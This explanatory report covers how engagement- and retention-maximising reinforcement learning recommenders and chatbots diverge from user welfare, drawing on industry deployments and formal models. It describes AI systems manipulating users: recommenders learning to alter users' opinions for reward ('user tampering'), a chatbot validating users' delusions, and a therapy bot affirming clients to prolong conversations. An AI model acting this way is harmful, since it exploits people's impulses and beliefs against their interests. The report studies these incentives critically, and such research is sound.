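# Engagement-maximising reinforcement learning agents and their divergence from user welfare

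## What an engagement-maximising agent is

An engagement-maximising agent is software that learns from experience which actions keep people using a product, and takes those actions. The product may be a video feed, a chatbot or an assistant that works inside other programs. *Engagement* means observable use, such as clicks, session length, messages sent or approval ratings. *Retention* means whether and how often a person comes back. *User welfare* means how well off the person is by some stated standard other than engagement. Most of the problems in this subject arise because software can count clicks and return visits but has no comparable way to measure welfare.

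Developers usually build such an agent with reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program tries actions, receives a number after each one, and adjusts itself to increase the total.

### A video feed as a learning problem

In an app that shows one short clip at a time, the *state* is the agent's record of the viewer before each clip. The *action* is the choice of the next clip, and the *reward* is a number the agent receives in return, such as the seconds watched. The *policy* is the rule, now usually a neural network, that picks an action in each state. In *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Song and colleagues (2019) worked on a product feed with engineers at the Chinese retailer JD.com. Their state was the sequence of items the feed had shown so far, along with what the user did with each item and how long the user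 stayed on it.

The record shows only part of the *user state*, this report's term for the opinions, habits, mood or trust that affect how the person responds later. The clips may change the user state, which makes a feed a more unusual learning problem than a board game.

An agent that always plays the clip it currently rates highest never learns about the others, so it also needs *exploration*, the deliberate trying of uncertain choices. Ie, Hsu and colleagues (2019) measured the benefit of exploration in *RECSIM*, a Google platform for simulating the users of recommender systems. Their simulated users had fixed tastes that the agent could not see. Where taste mattered more than an item's general quality, random recommendations drew clicks 15.0% of the time, a rule aimed at the average user 17.6%, and an agent that explored systematically 25.2%. On a live platform, exploration means showing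 real people items that there is less evidence they will like.

The last piece is the *discount factor*, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they are. In an invented example, clip A holds a viewer for 60 seconds and leads to 10 seconds of watching at every later step, while clip B, the opening of a serial, holds the viewer for 40 seconds and leads to 20 at every later step. With γ = 0, the agent counts only the present and prefers A, 60 to 40. With γ = 0.9, the later steps carry a total weight of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, so the agent prefers B, 220 to 150. The preference switches at γ = 2/3. The discount factor therefore sets the agent's *horizon*, which is how far into the future it counts reward. An agent with γ = 0 is called *myopic*.

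Put together, the agent searches for the policy π that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]$$

Here r_t is the engagement at step t, and the expectation averages over the viewers and chance events that the policy meets. One can write a second sum beside it:

$$W(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,w_t\right]$$

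In W, w_t is the amount that step t adds to or takes from the viewer's welfare, by whatever standard a study has chosen (a later section discusses this contested choice). The agent never observes w_t, which does no harm if the policies with the highest J also have the highest W. If they don't, nothing in the training data will show it. For example, one viewer may spend forty minutes on plumbing videos and fix a sink, while another watches videos for forty minutes when they should be asleep. The log records the same forty minutes for both, and the learning rule strengthens the agent's choices that led to them.

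Writers sometimes call such an agent "self-interested". The word describes the agent's objective, which includes J but not W, and doesn't imply that the software has awareness or intent. Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter argued early on, in *Unknowable Manipulators* (2017), that a harmful strategy doesn't require intent from the operator either. They drew an analogy with a program that learned an Atari boxing game and found that it could win by trapping its opponent in a corner, an exploit nobody had designed. They suggested that an algorithm with enough user data and feedback might find equivalent weaknesses in people, but they didn't support this with an experiment.

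### What counts as reward

"Engagement" covers several quantities, and maximising one can lead to a different policy from maximising another. A click reward depends on the user's immediate response, a session-length reward on how many more steps the user stays, and a retention reward on the user's next visit. An approval reward depends on a thumbs-up, a rating, or the user's choice between two answers. Chatbots are the main case of approval reward and have their own section below.

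Zou and colleagues combined several of these in a weighted sum: the number of clicks, the number of further scrolls, and a return term equal to a constant divided by the time between visits. The return term gives the agent 24 times as much reward when a user comes back after an hour as when they come back after a day. They argued that people use a system more often when it satisfies them, so the gap between visits can reflect satisfaction. This is a reasonable guess about many users, but it assumes a relationship between J and W that the agent can't check.

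The same assumption appears even when human judgement supplies the reward. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *PrefRec*, trained a recommender on "human preferences", which come from a teacher rather than from the users. The teacher, who may be a crowdworker or a simple program, compares two histories of user behaviour and marks as better the one in which the user becomes more active. A neural network then learns a reward that reproduces these judgements.

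The choice of reward affects which kind of engagement a recommender favours. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares two reward sources for the same recommender at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. Rewards from a learned model favoured interactions such as likes, while rewards from real user feedback favoured time in the app.

### One step or many

A *bandit* is the simplest kind of learner that explores. It treats each recommendation as a separate bet and asks which clip will do best now, given what it knows. It may learn a great deal about a viewer, but it takes no account of the possibility that today's clip changes the viewer. A planning agent does. It estimates, for each state s and action a, a value

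$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

where s′ is the state that follows. An action can therefore score well with a poor immediate reward, provided that it moves the user into a state from which more reward will come.

Whether planning helps depends on whether current recommendations affect later engagement. In the RECSIM test with fixed tastes, the bandit scored 25.2% and a deep planning agent 23.3%. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) instead simulated users whose interests shifted with what they watched. Planning then produced clearly more engagement than myopic recommendation, because the agent could draw users away from low-quality topics towards ones with more long-term value. This was benign in the simulation because the designers had made the good topics the rewarding ones, but the algorithm would have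 moved users just as readily towards any topic that increased its reward.

Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, isolated the effect of the horizon. They built a simulator from Kuaishou's interaction logs and trained the same basic agent twice to minimise the time until users came back. The average gap was 2.001 days with γ = 0 across sessions, which counts only the next return, and 1.961 days with γ = 0.9. Adding techniques for handling noisy, delayed rewards cut it to 1.892 days, a bigger improvement than the longer horizon gave.

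### Where such agents are in use

The idea that recommendation is a decision problem, not just a prediction of tastes, dates from the early 2000s. In *An MDP-Based Recommender System* (2013, first presented in 2002), Shani, Brafman and Heckerman gave the example of an electronics shop choosing whether to recommend a video camera, which the customer would buy with probability 0.5, or a video recorder, with probability 0.6. The shop may do better recommending the camera, even if it earns less profit on that sale, because camera owners come back for accessories. The rewards in their model were the site's utilities. They already recognised the gap between this objective and predicting users' interests, but treated it as a technical problem in evaluation. Their system would look bad on standard accuracy tests because it recommends items by their expected value to the site rather than their likely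 interest to the user.

Early systems handled only hundreds of items and a few thousand users. The scale changed in 2018, when Chen, Beutel and colleagues put a reinforcement learner into YouTube's production system to choose among millions of videos (*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*). They described the aim as users' long-term satisfaction and measured it by signals such as clicks and watch time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports the live results, in which the full method raised viewing time by 0.85% while the number of videos viewed fell by 0.16%.

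Kuaishou went further and made retention itself the reward. The agent, described by Cai and colleagues, chooses videos indirectly. It sets eight weights on predictions such as watch time, likes and comments, and the app shows the six top-scoring videos. In a live test lasting more than 100 days, it raised how often people opened the app by 0.45% and daily active users by 0.2%, and the company launched it fully. These small gains were over a ranking that another optimiser had already tuned, so they don't show how either system compares with a feed that has no such tuning.

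Platforms continue to train recommenders to increase engagement. Kuaishou's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) attributes a 0.26% rise in time spent in the main app to reinforcement learning, and the report on OneRec's successor calls that time the most important metric. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that a Pinterest ranking model trained to predict revisits raised the number of active users by roughly 0.1%. The test ran for two months in 2025, with about 12 million users in each group. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader Pinterest system that now covers the home feed, related images, search and notifications.

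The Pinterest system's ideal objective is a discounted sum of return visits, almost exactly J, but its engineers chose not to use policy-gradient reinforcement learning, which they consider hard to train and deploy across products. Instead, they looked for behaviour within a session that predicts later return. They focused on people who went from using the site on at most one day in each of two weeks to at least three days in each of the next two, about 4% of the low-use group. Saves and deep browsing predicted this change, while shallow clicking did not, once they controlled for how much a person had seen. They then trained ordinary supervised models to promote items that lead to saves and deep browsing. A system can therefore maximise engagement in effect without being a reinforcement learner in the textbook sense. Pinterest's headline measure, the "successful session", is any session in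 which the user saves, searches, clicks or does something similar.

The public record on chatbots is thinner. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, but that it does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows the product is "useful enough to come back to". Zou and colleagues made the same inference about shopping feeds. A New York Times investigation in November 2025, which The Star reprinted as *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), gave a less favourable account. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, daily and weekly return rates became key measures of success inside the company. An extract in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*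 adds that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone objected to a model in spring 2025, and that managers overruled the team when A/B tests, which give two versions to two random groups of users, showed that people kept coming back.

OpenAI says that it tracks whether users return, and journalists who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees say that return rates decided at least one release. The claim that such selection teaches chatbots to retain users is an inference that goes beyond this evidence. The forum post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that the possibility is worth worrying about, but it also gives the best reason for doubt, which is that each test yields only one bit of information, whether to keep or drop the update, while a video feed gets a reward after every clip. The post argues that A/B testing probably hasn't shaped chatbots much so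 far, but that the pressure is likely to grow.

### Why researchers simulate users

Much of the evidence about what these agents learn comes from simulated people, partly because experiments on real people could harm them. An untrained agent makes bad choices in order to learn, and Zou and colleagues note that letting it practise on customers would annoy them. The problem is much worse in a study of manipulation or compulsive use, because the researcher would have to allow participants to be harmed.

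Simulation also lets the experimenter measure welfare. In one RECSIM environment, items range from "chocolate", which gets a lot of immediate engagement, to "kale", which gets less but tends to raise the user's satisfaction. Satisfaction is a number inside the simulated user, which the experimenter can read at every step while the agent observes only behaviour. This is the situation of J and W above, except that the experimenter can compute both. The experimenter can also repeat the experiment with several agents, using users drawn from the same population and starting from the same condition, which no live platform can offer.

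Simulation sacrifices realism. Chen and colleagues judged that realistic simulation was not viable for YouTube, and RECSIM's developers did not expect anyone to deploy policies learned in it. Language models may make simulations more realistic. *RecoWorld* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a design from Meta, proposes simulated users that explain why they are about to leave and ask for something different. The proposal has no experimental results yet, and its reward is again the time the simulated user spends in the session.

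A simulated engagement maximiser needs something to stand against, and the studies in later sections use three kinds of comparison:

- A *cooperative baseline* is an agent whose objective or rule is to benefit the user or the group of users.
- An *adversarial baseline* is an agent whose objective or rule is to produce the harmful outcome directly.
- A *neutral baseline* is a condition with random choices, a simple fixed rule or no agent at all.

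## When longer or more frequent use leaves a user worse off

People usually decide one clip at a time whether to stay in an app, and those small decisions can add up to an evening they wouldn't have chosen. Engagement then rises while welfare falls, even if nobody at the company wants that. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a small mathematical model of this behaviour and gives the conditions under which a longer session means a happier or less happy user.

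An app can be compared to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may have loved the chips, or may be hoping the host will move the bowl out of reach. A host who judges only by how much guests eat will refill it either way.

### A user with two minds

The model splits the user into two decision-makers. System 2 is reflective and looks ahead, while system 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. Kleinberg and colleagues take system 2's preferences as what the person actually wants, so welfare in this model means system 2's gains and losses. Four numbers describe a feed and its user:

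- v is the average value of an item to system 2, for as long as system 2 still wants more.
- W is the outside option, the value of whatever else the person could do in the time one item takes. (This W is a single number, unrelated to the welfare sum W(π) in the previous section.)
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's "moreishness".

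A session has two phases. In the first, the user's system 2 preferences favour continuing. The user consumes at least one item, and the phase ends after each item with probability 1 − q, so it lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. Each item in this phase brings a net gain of v − W.

Once system 2 wants no more items, the user leaves only after an item that doesn't appeal to system 1. If the last wanted item didn't appeal to system 1, the user leaves at once. Otherwise the user consumes another item, which may also appeal to system 1. The chance of at least one unwanted item is p, of at least two p², and so on, so the average number is p + p² + … = p/(1 − p). Each unwanted item takes up time worth W and brings system 2 no benefit.

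Adding the phases gives the expected session length T and the expected net welfare S of someone who uses the app:

$$\mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$\mathbb{E}[S]=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

In the published formula, welfare never falls below zero because System 2 also decides whether to open the app. A user who foresees a loss doesn't open it, so their session length is zero.

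Now take two feeds whose items are worth v = 1.5 to a user whose outside option is W = 1.

| | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| q, chance that system 2 still wants more | 0.8 | 0.875 |
| p, chance that impulse carries the user on | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Wanted items | 5 | 8 |
| Unwanted items | 4 | 1 |
| **Session length** | **9** | **9** |
| Gain from wanted items | 2.5 | 4 |
| Cost of unwanted items | 4 | 1 |
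| **Net welfare** | **−1.5** | **+3** |

These feeds look the same in a log of average session lengths. But a user has a nine-item session on feed A only if they misjudge what is coming. Someone who believes p is 0.6 expects to gain 1 from a visit, opens the app, and loses 1.5.

Asking users afterwards how satisfied they were would help tell the two feeds apart. Kleinberg and colleagues work out how satisfaction should vary with session length. With these numbers, the average user who has just consumed 20 items is 4.25 worse off on feed A and 8 better off on feed B. But surveys produce far less data than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out what kind of content a platform has, and then deciding how far to trust the engagement data.

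### The cold-turkey exit

Suppose a platform keeps q at 0.8 and v at 1.5 while making its content steadily more moreish, and the user judges each visit correctly.

| p | Session length | Net welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.714 (exactly 5/7) | 7.5 | 0 |
| anything higher | 0 | 0 |

Each increase in moreishness up to 5/7 lengthens sessions, so it looks like progress to a team that watches session length. At the next step the user quits, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves the user with no net benefit. They also note that people who publicly announce that they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users. Their model explains this, because sessions are longest just before the user quits.

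A real platform can't adjust p directly. It changes things it can observe, such as the mix of genres, and each choice comes with its own p, q and v, which the platform doesn't observe. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of available combinations the *content manifold*. Depending on the direction, moving along it may lengthen sessions because the content has become more worthwhile or because it has become harder to put down. Kleinberg and colleagues describe some manifolds as junk food and others as salad.

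Content that appeals to system 1 may also be more enjoyable to system 2, so impulsive appeal isn't always bad for the user. Suppose an item's value rises with moreishness, as v = 1.5 + 0.8p, while q and W stay as they were. Welfare then climbs from 2.5 at p = 0 to 3.5 at p = 0.5, while sessions grow from five items to six. Beyond that point, sessions keep growing but welfare falls. The longest sessions, of about 11 items, come at p ≈ 0.86, where welfare has fallen to zero. A platform that stopped at p = 0.5 would serve its users well, but it couldn't identify that point from its session data.

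According to a theorem in the paper, if the content that maximises engagement differs from the content that is best for the user, the engagement-maximising content is either more moreish or holds system 2's interest for longer while offering less value per item. The second case can occur without any impulse. With a good pair of instructional videos (v = 2, q = 0.5, p = 0), the user watches two items and ends up 2 better off. With a padded series on the same subject (v = 1.2, q = 0.8, p = 0), the user watches five items and ends up only 1 better off, even though engagement is higher.

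The paper also gives two conditions under which maximising engagement is nearly harmless: no content is very moreish, and all of it has roughly equal value. These may hold for some services, but they depend on the content, and a platform can't confirm them from engagement alone.

### Why good intentions don't fix it

The divergence can arise even without advertising revenue. Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform whose only aim is to make its users better off. The platform still goes wrong because it treats what people do as evidence of what they want, an assumption that economists call *revealed preference*. The assumption works when p = 0, at least for content of similar value. When p is high, a platform that runs an A/B test and keeps the version with longer sessions may be choosing the version that people regret. A charity running the platform, or a volunteer who wrote a browser plug-in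 to re-rank the feed according to the user's activity, would have the same data and could make the same mistake.

The same problem affects design decisions. Autoplay raises p by removing a moment when system 2 could have intervened. A longer menu of suggested videos lets system 2 choose something better, but it also shows more thumbnails, any of which may trigger system 1. A platform that sets menu length by testing for engagement will tend to offer more options than is good for the user. This doesn't always happen, because people who fear watching longer than they intend may become choosier when the menu grows. In one of the paper's examples, the longer menu leaves them better off and consuming less.

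### What return visits reveal

Session length is easy to criticise, and several of the companies in the previous section have moved towards retention. The argument for retention is that a person may get stuck in a bad session but won't keep returning for more.

The two-system model supports this argument when users have foresight. Rearranging the welfare formula shows that such a user opens the app only if

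$$\frac{v/(1-q)}{\mathbb{E}[T]}\;\geq\;W$$

The left side is the average value of all the items in a session, including the unwanted ones. It is 7.5/9, or 0.83, for feed A and 12/9, or 1.33, for feed B. If people's outside options are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, a third of them will open feed A and five-sixths will open feed B. The feeds have the same session length, but the number of visitors distinguishes them. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend this kind of check, because long sessions combined with fewer visitors suggest junk food. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea with a statistical model, developed at Meta, that separates utility from engagement by treating the probability of a return visit as evidence of lasting satisfaction.

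Some evidence from Pinterest suggests that rewarding retention favours different content from rewarding clicks. When Wang and colleagues rewarded recommendations that led people to download or screenshot something, weekly active users rose by 0.1%. The team also penalised recommendations that led only to shallow clicks. The home feed's overall metrics improved, but longer measurement showed retention and engagement declining among users outside the core group. A brief test that looked only at averages would have missed this decline. None of these tests measured welfare, so they support the claim that retention differs from clicks but don't show that rewarding retention protects users.

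### A platform that can lose its users

*Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) strengthens the argument for retention with a model in which every item earns the platform some revenue and raises or lowers the user's accumulated satisfaction. The more satisfied the user is, the more likely they are to be present at the next step. While the user is away, the platform earns nothing and can't do anything to bring them back. Showing the item that earns the most now is therefore often a mistake, because it makes future visits less likely.

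How strongly this protects the user depends on *friction*, meaning how much less likely a user who has left is to return than a current user is to stay. The two are equally likely when there is no friction, and users who leave never return when friction is complete.

One of their examples has three levels of satisfaction. A user who dislikes the app quits, a user who moderately enjoys it turns up 60% of the time, and an enthusiast turns up 99% of the time. The platform's discount factor is 0.9, and an ordinary item earns 1. The platform can earn more by showing something that lowers satisfaction by the same amount, or give up revenue to raise it. Suppose, to put numbers on the example, that the user starts at the very bottom of the moderate range and is 4 points short of enthusiasm, and that no single item can shift satisfaction by more than 4 points. The platform's total discounted revenue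 is then:

| Strategy | Users come back freely | Leaving is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Take 4 extra now and lose the user | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Keep the user moderately satisfied | **6.4** | 2.2 |
| Give up 4 now to create an enthusiast | 5.9 | **5.2** |

The platform invests in the user only when it can't count on a second chance. Calvano and colleagues prove the general version, in which, for suitable thresholds, greater friction leaves the user more satisfied at every step after the first. So people who drift back easily may get worse service because they drift back. The authors note that an app with push notifications probably has less friction than a website without them. On this account, notifications make it cheaper for a platform to disappoint people. (A more addictive rival has the opposite effect, as people who switch to it are less likely to return.)

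Even when the threat of losing users works, users gain little from it. If revenue trades off against satisfaction at a constant rate, and a user's chance of visiting rises in steps with satisfaction, the platform's best policy ends in one of two ways. It may hold satisfaction exactly at one of the steps, giving the user no more than that level of attendance requires, or it may show the highest-earning content forever and let satisfaction fall without limit. In theory, a platform will keep satisfaction above a given level when a user is worth enough over their lifetime and their visits respond strongly enough to how they have been treated.

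The platform in this model maximises revenue, so these results don't transfer directly to an agent rewarded only for visits. That agent would have an incentive to raise satisfaction, but only because the model assumes that satisfaction brings people back. The case for retention depends mostly on that assumption.

### Breaks that increase use

In *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, Saig and Rosenfeld (2023) offer another reason for optimism. An engagement maximiser may sometimes keep people most engaged by suggesting that they take a break. They use ecologists' equations for predators and prey, with consumption as the predator and interest as the prey. Good recommendations speed up consumption, which uses up interest, and when interest runs low, consumption collapses until interest recovers.

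If the platform replaces a share b of its recommendations with suggestions to take a break, the long-run rate of use is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1-b}\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\cdot\frac{1}{1-b}\right)$$

where α is how quickly engagement fades by itself and β is how strongly the recommendations renew it. The best share of breaks is 1 − 2α/β, or zero if that is negative. For a user with α/β = 0.25, the platform should replace half of its recommendations, and long-run use goes up by a third. For a user with α/β above 0.5, breaks only reduce use, and the platform shouldn't suggest any.

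Saig and Rosenfeld tested the method on simulated users, with tastes taken from about a million film ratings by 6,040 people. A personalised break schedule raised long-term engagement by 5.98% compared with a feed that had no breaks. A simpler rule, calling for a break whenever consumption passed a fixed limit, gained 5.74% when the researchers chose the limit in hindsight. With a slightly lower limit, the breaks were counterproductive. The simulated users followed a discrete version of the researchers' own equations, so the experiment shows that the method can find a good schedule if interest runs down in this way, but not whether real people's interest does.

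For the break schedule to protect people, their well-being must also rise and fall with their long-term engagement. Saig and Rosenfeld assume this link but don't measure it. If it doesn't hold, the algorithm has only found the pattern of breaks that gets people to consume the most.

Kleinberg and colleagues instead model a break as a low-value item that doesn't appeal to impulse, which helps by giving system 2 a chance to end the session. Suppose that one item in ten is a break that is worth nothing and leaves the user's appetite for content unchanged. On feed A, the loss shrinks from 1.5 to about 0.6 and the session gets shorter. On feed B, the gain drops from 3 to about 2.3, because there was little impulse to interrupt. Breaks can therefore be used to restore self-control or to increase total use, and a company that judges its breaks by retention will select those that increase use.

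Chatbots have break reminders too. OpenAI introduced them in August 2025 for long ChatGPT sessions. Users see a question about whether this is a good time for a break and a button to keep chatting. The company said it would keep adjusting when and how the reminders appear so that they feel "natural and helpful". Based on the two-system model, a more informative test would be how many people leave as soon as they see a reminder. If many do, impulse was probably keeping them there.

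### Why people return to things that make them worse off

OpenAI also argues that its goals match its users', because people whom ChatGPT helps will want it to do more and will remain subscribers. That is plausible, but it implies only that people who are helped will return. Using return visits to measure welfare assumes that people who return have been helped, which doesn't follow if they have other reasons to return.

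One such reason is that users can misjudge what a visit will be worth. The protective version of the two-system model assumes that users can estimate this overall value, though they don't need to know p, q and v separately. Someone who mistakenly thinks feed A has a p of 0.6 will return every day and count as a retained user. Experience might correct the mistake, but a feed that keeps learning also keeps changing, which makes it harder for the user to learn what to expect. Some visits also bypass the user's decision altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of embedded media, where a friend's message shows a clip to someone who never chose to open the app.

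Habit is a more serious difficulty, because the model leaves it out. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish moreishness from addiction, in which past consumption changes how much a person values consuming and how they feel without it. The users in their model don't change from one visit to the next. Suppose instead that months of heavy use have left someone's evenings emptier, so that their outside option drops from 1 to 0.8. Feed A, which wasn't worth opening before, now yields a small gain of 0.3 per visit. The person starts coming back, which is the right choice in their new circumstances, but retention has improved because the rest of their life has got worse.

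*Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) is candid about how close the two goals can be. The researchers found severe addiction patterns in large-scale data from short-video users and built a simulator to help platforms and regulators reduce them. In their discussion, they add that platforms could use the same mechanisms for growth. Similar content appears to be a main cause of fatigue, so a platform that knows where fatigue sets in could schedule its videos to keep adults coming back without reaching "the threshold of burnout". This is Saig and Rosenfeld's idea of sustainable engagement, applied to behaviour that the researchers themselves describe as addictive. (A later section covers simulations in which the habit itself forms.)

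People also return because they have nothing better to do. When W is low, even a poor feed is enough to bring them back, and the visit shows only that the feed beat the alternative. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) build their model in *Recommendation and Temptation* around these alternatives. Each item has some *enrichment*, the value that the user would want to optimise for, and some *temptation*, its immediate pull. The user always has an option off the platform and picks whichever option scores highest on a weighted mix of the two qualities.

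Simply recommending the most enriching items doesn't work in this model, because people may not choose them. One of the researchers once rented the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched after four months, and eventually saw it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do. Anwar and colleagues prove that, with full knowledge of the user's tastes and of how likely each alternative is, the best strategy is to recommend whatever gives the highest expected enrichment after allowing for what the user will choose.

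Whether a platform should try to keep a user depends on what the user would otherwise do. If a person would otherwise spend the time doomscrolling, the platform should be tempting enough to keep them and then offer the best content it can. If a student is putting off revising for an exam, the platform should recommend something dull, or nothing at all. An agent rewarded for retention will try to keep both users, because either one's absence counts as a failure under its reward. This is roughly right for the first user, at least as far as keeping them, but it is the opposite of what the agent should do for the student.

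The protection that retention offers therefore depends on the user. Retention is probably a reasonable guide to welfare for people who can predict how a visit will go, have decent alternatives and can stop without much trouble. It is least reliable for people who are lonely, bored or already hooked, for whom the difference between J and W matters most. A longer horizon doesn't remove the problem, because an agent that plans over many visits has more to gain from changing the user in ways that make later visits easier to obtain (see the next section).

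### What it costs to retrain the algorithm

Besides leaving, people defend themselves by trying to teach a feed what they want, for instance by scrolling past things they would secretly enjoy. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyses when this is worth the effort.

In Shirali's model, system 2 decides whether to engage with an item, and system 1 decides for how long. Tempting items keep all users engaged for longer than rewarding items do, but rewarding items are better for some users. One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Another is a therapy chatbot that can keep a conversation going by affirming whatever the client says, even though this hinders the client's progress. The algorithm maximises engagement and uses what users accept and refuse to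 update its estimate of what kind of user each one is. Refusing a tempting item therefore gives the algorithm information about the user, but the user misses out on enjoying the item.

Say that a tempting item is worth 8 to the user and a rewarding one 10. Refusing the tempting item costs 8 now. If the algorithm then switches, the user gains 2 at every later interaction. For a user who discounts the future by a factor γ at each step, refusing pays if

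$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}>8$$

which means that γ must be above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as an *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), which has to be longer than five interactions. The general threshold is the value of the rewarding item divided by the difference between the two values. If the tempting item were worth 9, the user would have to look more than ten interactions ahead, since refusing would cost more and achieve less. A user with a shorter horizon does best, by their own reckoning, to accept the tempting item every time, and the algorithm goes on supplying it. Shirali describes such users as aligned to the algorithm's objective, when the hope was to align the algorithm to theirs.

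This burden depends on the other users. If enough people share a preference for the rewarding item and are known to refuse the tempting one, the algorithm will offer the rewarding item from the start and nobody has to sacrifice anything. The burden falls on people with minority tastes, whom the algorithm initially treats like everyone else. Refusing the tempting item also takes the same foresight that would have kept a user away from feed A, so someone who lacks it has neither defence.

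Shirali proposes a signal designed to take a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest. If tempting items hold people twice as long as rewarding ones and the click lowers the user's payoff by 1, the required horizon falls from 5 interactions to 3.5. It falls because the click conveys some of the user's preference, so the user can accept the tempting item almost half the time without leading the algorithm to infer that they want more of it. The analysis is purely theoretical, and it assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm correctly infers how they behave. In practice, a "not interested" button will help only if the platform uses the clicks to change what it recommends.

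## How a learning agent comes to change its users' opinions

Shirali's users try to change what an algorithm infers about them, but an algorithm can also change its users. In 2019 the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested that a recommender trained by reinforcement learning might learn to alter people's interests and beliefs because doing so would increase its long-term reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, formally defined this idea and tested it on simulated users. Their term, *user tampering*, here means changing a user's preferences or opinions because the change makes later engagement easier to obtain.

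The argument that agents will learn to do this has four premises:

- The agent's choices alter the user state.
- The user state affects later engagement.
- Training gives earlier choices credit for later engagement.
- Learning finds the alterations that pay.

A change in a user's opinions is not necessarily bad for the user. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) covers the wider class of cases in which an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. One of its examples is a collision alarm that makes its own predictions wrong by helping drivers avoid crashes, as its designers want.

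### What a feed can change

Krueger and colleagues cite experiments in which seeing a false news story once made people more likely to believe it. But a feed may not change what people want. When someone starts clicking on cookery videos after seeing a few, the feed may have created the interest or only discovered it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes how discovery can happen. A recommender that underestimates a person's taste for some category rarely shows them that category, so it gets little evidence of the mistake. If a campaign temporarily boosts the category, the person's responses can enter the training data and change recommendations after the campaign ends, even if their tastes never changed.

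A rise in clicks after exposure is therefore weak evidence of a preference shift. The argument holds as long as some recommendations change some people's preferences, but measuring the size of the effect requires research on real users, which a later section covers.

A feed can also change its audience without changing anyone's mind. A news outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may attract people with extreme views and put off moderates. If the remaining readers are easier to predict, the outlet's recommender becomes more accurate, and the change in audience looks like an improvement in the recommender.

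An agent benefits from changing its users only if the change makes them engage more, and many changes might make a person harder to please. But an agent that learns by trial and error needs to find only a few changes that increase engagement. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Agent Incentives* that a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so a recommender could get more clicks by adding posts that provoke strong emotions.

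The agent doesn't have to observe the opinion it changes. In an example from Kasirzadeh and Evans, Alice and Bob have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The agent has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on a fourth article about federal politics. Her interest affects the agent's reward even though it isn't in the agent's data.

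### Drawing the incentive as a diagram

A *causal influence diagram* shows how an agent's choices can lead to reward. A square stands for the agent's decision, a diamond for its reward, and circles for everything else, and the arrows connecting them never form a loop. An arrow into a circle or diamond means that the item at its start can affect the item at its end, while an arrow into a square marks what the agent observes before it chooses.

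In a simple recommender described by Everitt and colleagues, the agent observes a model of the user's original opinions and chooses which posts to show. The posts affect clicks directly, and also indirectly by influencing the user's later opinions. The indirect route gives the agent what they call an *instrumental control incentive* on those opinions, meaning that controlling them is a way to get reward.

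To define this precisely, let X be the user's later opinions and U the number of clicks. Write X_d for the opinions the user would hold after seeing some other posts d, and U with subscript X_d for the clicks that the agent's actual choice would get from a user with those opinions. The agent has the incentive if, for every optimal policy π*,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[U_{X_d}\mid o\right]\neq\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[U\mid o\right]$$

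where o is what the agent observed. As an invented example, suppose the best posts get a click 60% of the time, but would get one only 50% of the time from a user whose opinions were those that neutral posts would have produced. Ten of the sixty percentage points then come through the change in opinion.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an incentive to influence a variable X exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through X, to the reward. The user's original opinions aren't on any such path, because posts can't change what the user believed before seeing them. If posts changed users' opinions but those changes didn't affect clicks, they would be a side effect that the agent had no incentive to produce.

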